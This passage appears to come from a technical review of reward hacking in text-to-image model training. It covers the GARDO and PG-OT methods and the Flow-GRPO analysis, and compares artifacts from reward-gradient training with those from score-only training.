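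This works only if the checking scores detect the fault. Aesthetic Score did worse than chance in Hong and colleagues' test, so an image with a duplicated limb could easily go unpenalized. GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of the trained model. This keeps the penalty from blocking progress, but the penalty no longer limits how far the trained model can move from the original base model.

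A third component of GARDO gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of the batch. In a test on a small artificial dataset, DDPO failed to raise the reward when the KL penalty was strong, and its samples collapsed into a few clusters when the penalty was weak. The full GARDO method found all the high-reward clusters.

### One target for every prompt

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (PG-OT) suggests that another cause is pushing all prompts toward one global score, as most methods do, even though the highest achievable score differs by prompt. PG-OT passes reward gradients back through the generator, but its analysis also applies to methods that use only the score.

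The paper writes the usual loss for image $x$ as

$$\mathcal L(x)=C-\sum_k w_k R^k(x)$$

where $R^k$ are the rewards, $w_k$ their weights and $C$ a supposed upper limit shared by all prompts. As evidence that the real limits differ, it shows that the scores of 50 images for each of 20 prompts cover different ranges.

In this formula $C$ is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient and cannot affect training, though the ranges may well differ. A more convincing version of the argument is that the loss has no stopping point, so once a prompt's images are about as good as they can get, training can raise the score only by exploiting the reward model.

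Flow-GRPO helps distinguish the two versions. It compares each image only with others generated for the same prompt, so it has no global target, yet its images still show reward hacking. But however good the images in a group are, at least one nearly always scores above the group's average, so training has no natural stopping point.

PG-OT sets a separate target for each prompt. In its offline version, it:

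1. generates a set of images for the prompt before training and scores them with every reward
2. keeps the Pareto front, the images that no other image matches or beats on every reward while doing strictly better on at least one
3. trains the generator to move the scores of worse images toward those on the front, using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total cost

The targets are scores that the generator has already reached, so extreme targets are less likely. But if the initial set contains a hacked image with high scores, those scores can become a target. For reward models that predict human choices well, an online version updates the front during training. GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse, and if it finds any, the method drops the responsible reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

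PG-OT also reports the share of individual images that improve on all rewards at once, which averages can hide. With two rewards, 47.98% of images beat the baseline on both, but with four, only 17.10% beat it on all four. People preferred its images in nearly 80% of comparisons. This is better evidence than the scores, though it does not show that the separate targets caused the preference.

The choice of reward matters. Training on CLIP score alone for 400 steps raised CLIP score by 7.27% but lowered HPS by 2.78%. The paper classifies CLIP as a weak reward because it predicted human choices only 60.30% of the time, compared with 72.88% for HPS and 87.58% for ICT. Ba and colleagues developed ICT and also built one of the two test datasets, which may have favored ICT.

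### Comparison with gradient methods

Several failures look much the same with and without reward gradients, so they evidently do not require them. Hong and colleagues' training on HPS without reward gradients led to oversaturated images, and Clark and colleagues' gradient-based training on HPSv2 also made images more colorful and less photorealistic. Malformed bodies appeared both in Hong and colleagues' images and in those Kim and Sim obtained with reward gradients. Both kinds of training can also make images less varied.

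The match is less certain for fine texture. The excess detail in Wang and Yu's images resembles the high-frequency artifacts that Ma and colleagues reported after training FLUX.1-dev on the HPSv3 gradient, but neither group measured a spectrum. Hong and colleagues mention no grain or grid patterns in the Janus-Pro images.

None of this shows whether reward gradients make the artifacts worse. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Wang and Yu trained the same generator with and without reward gradients and compared the images at equal reward. One way to do this would be to train FLUX.1-dev on PickScore with both DRaFT and Flow-GRPO, then compare checkpoints with the same average score. If the DRaFT images had more high-frequency power and people liked them less, the gradient would be adding damage beyond what optimizing the score causes by itself.
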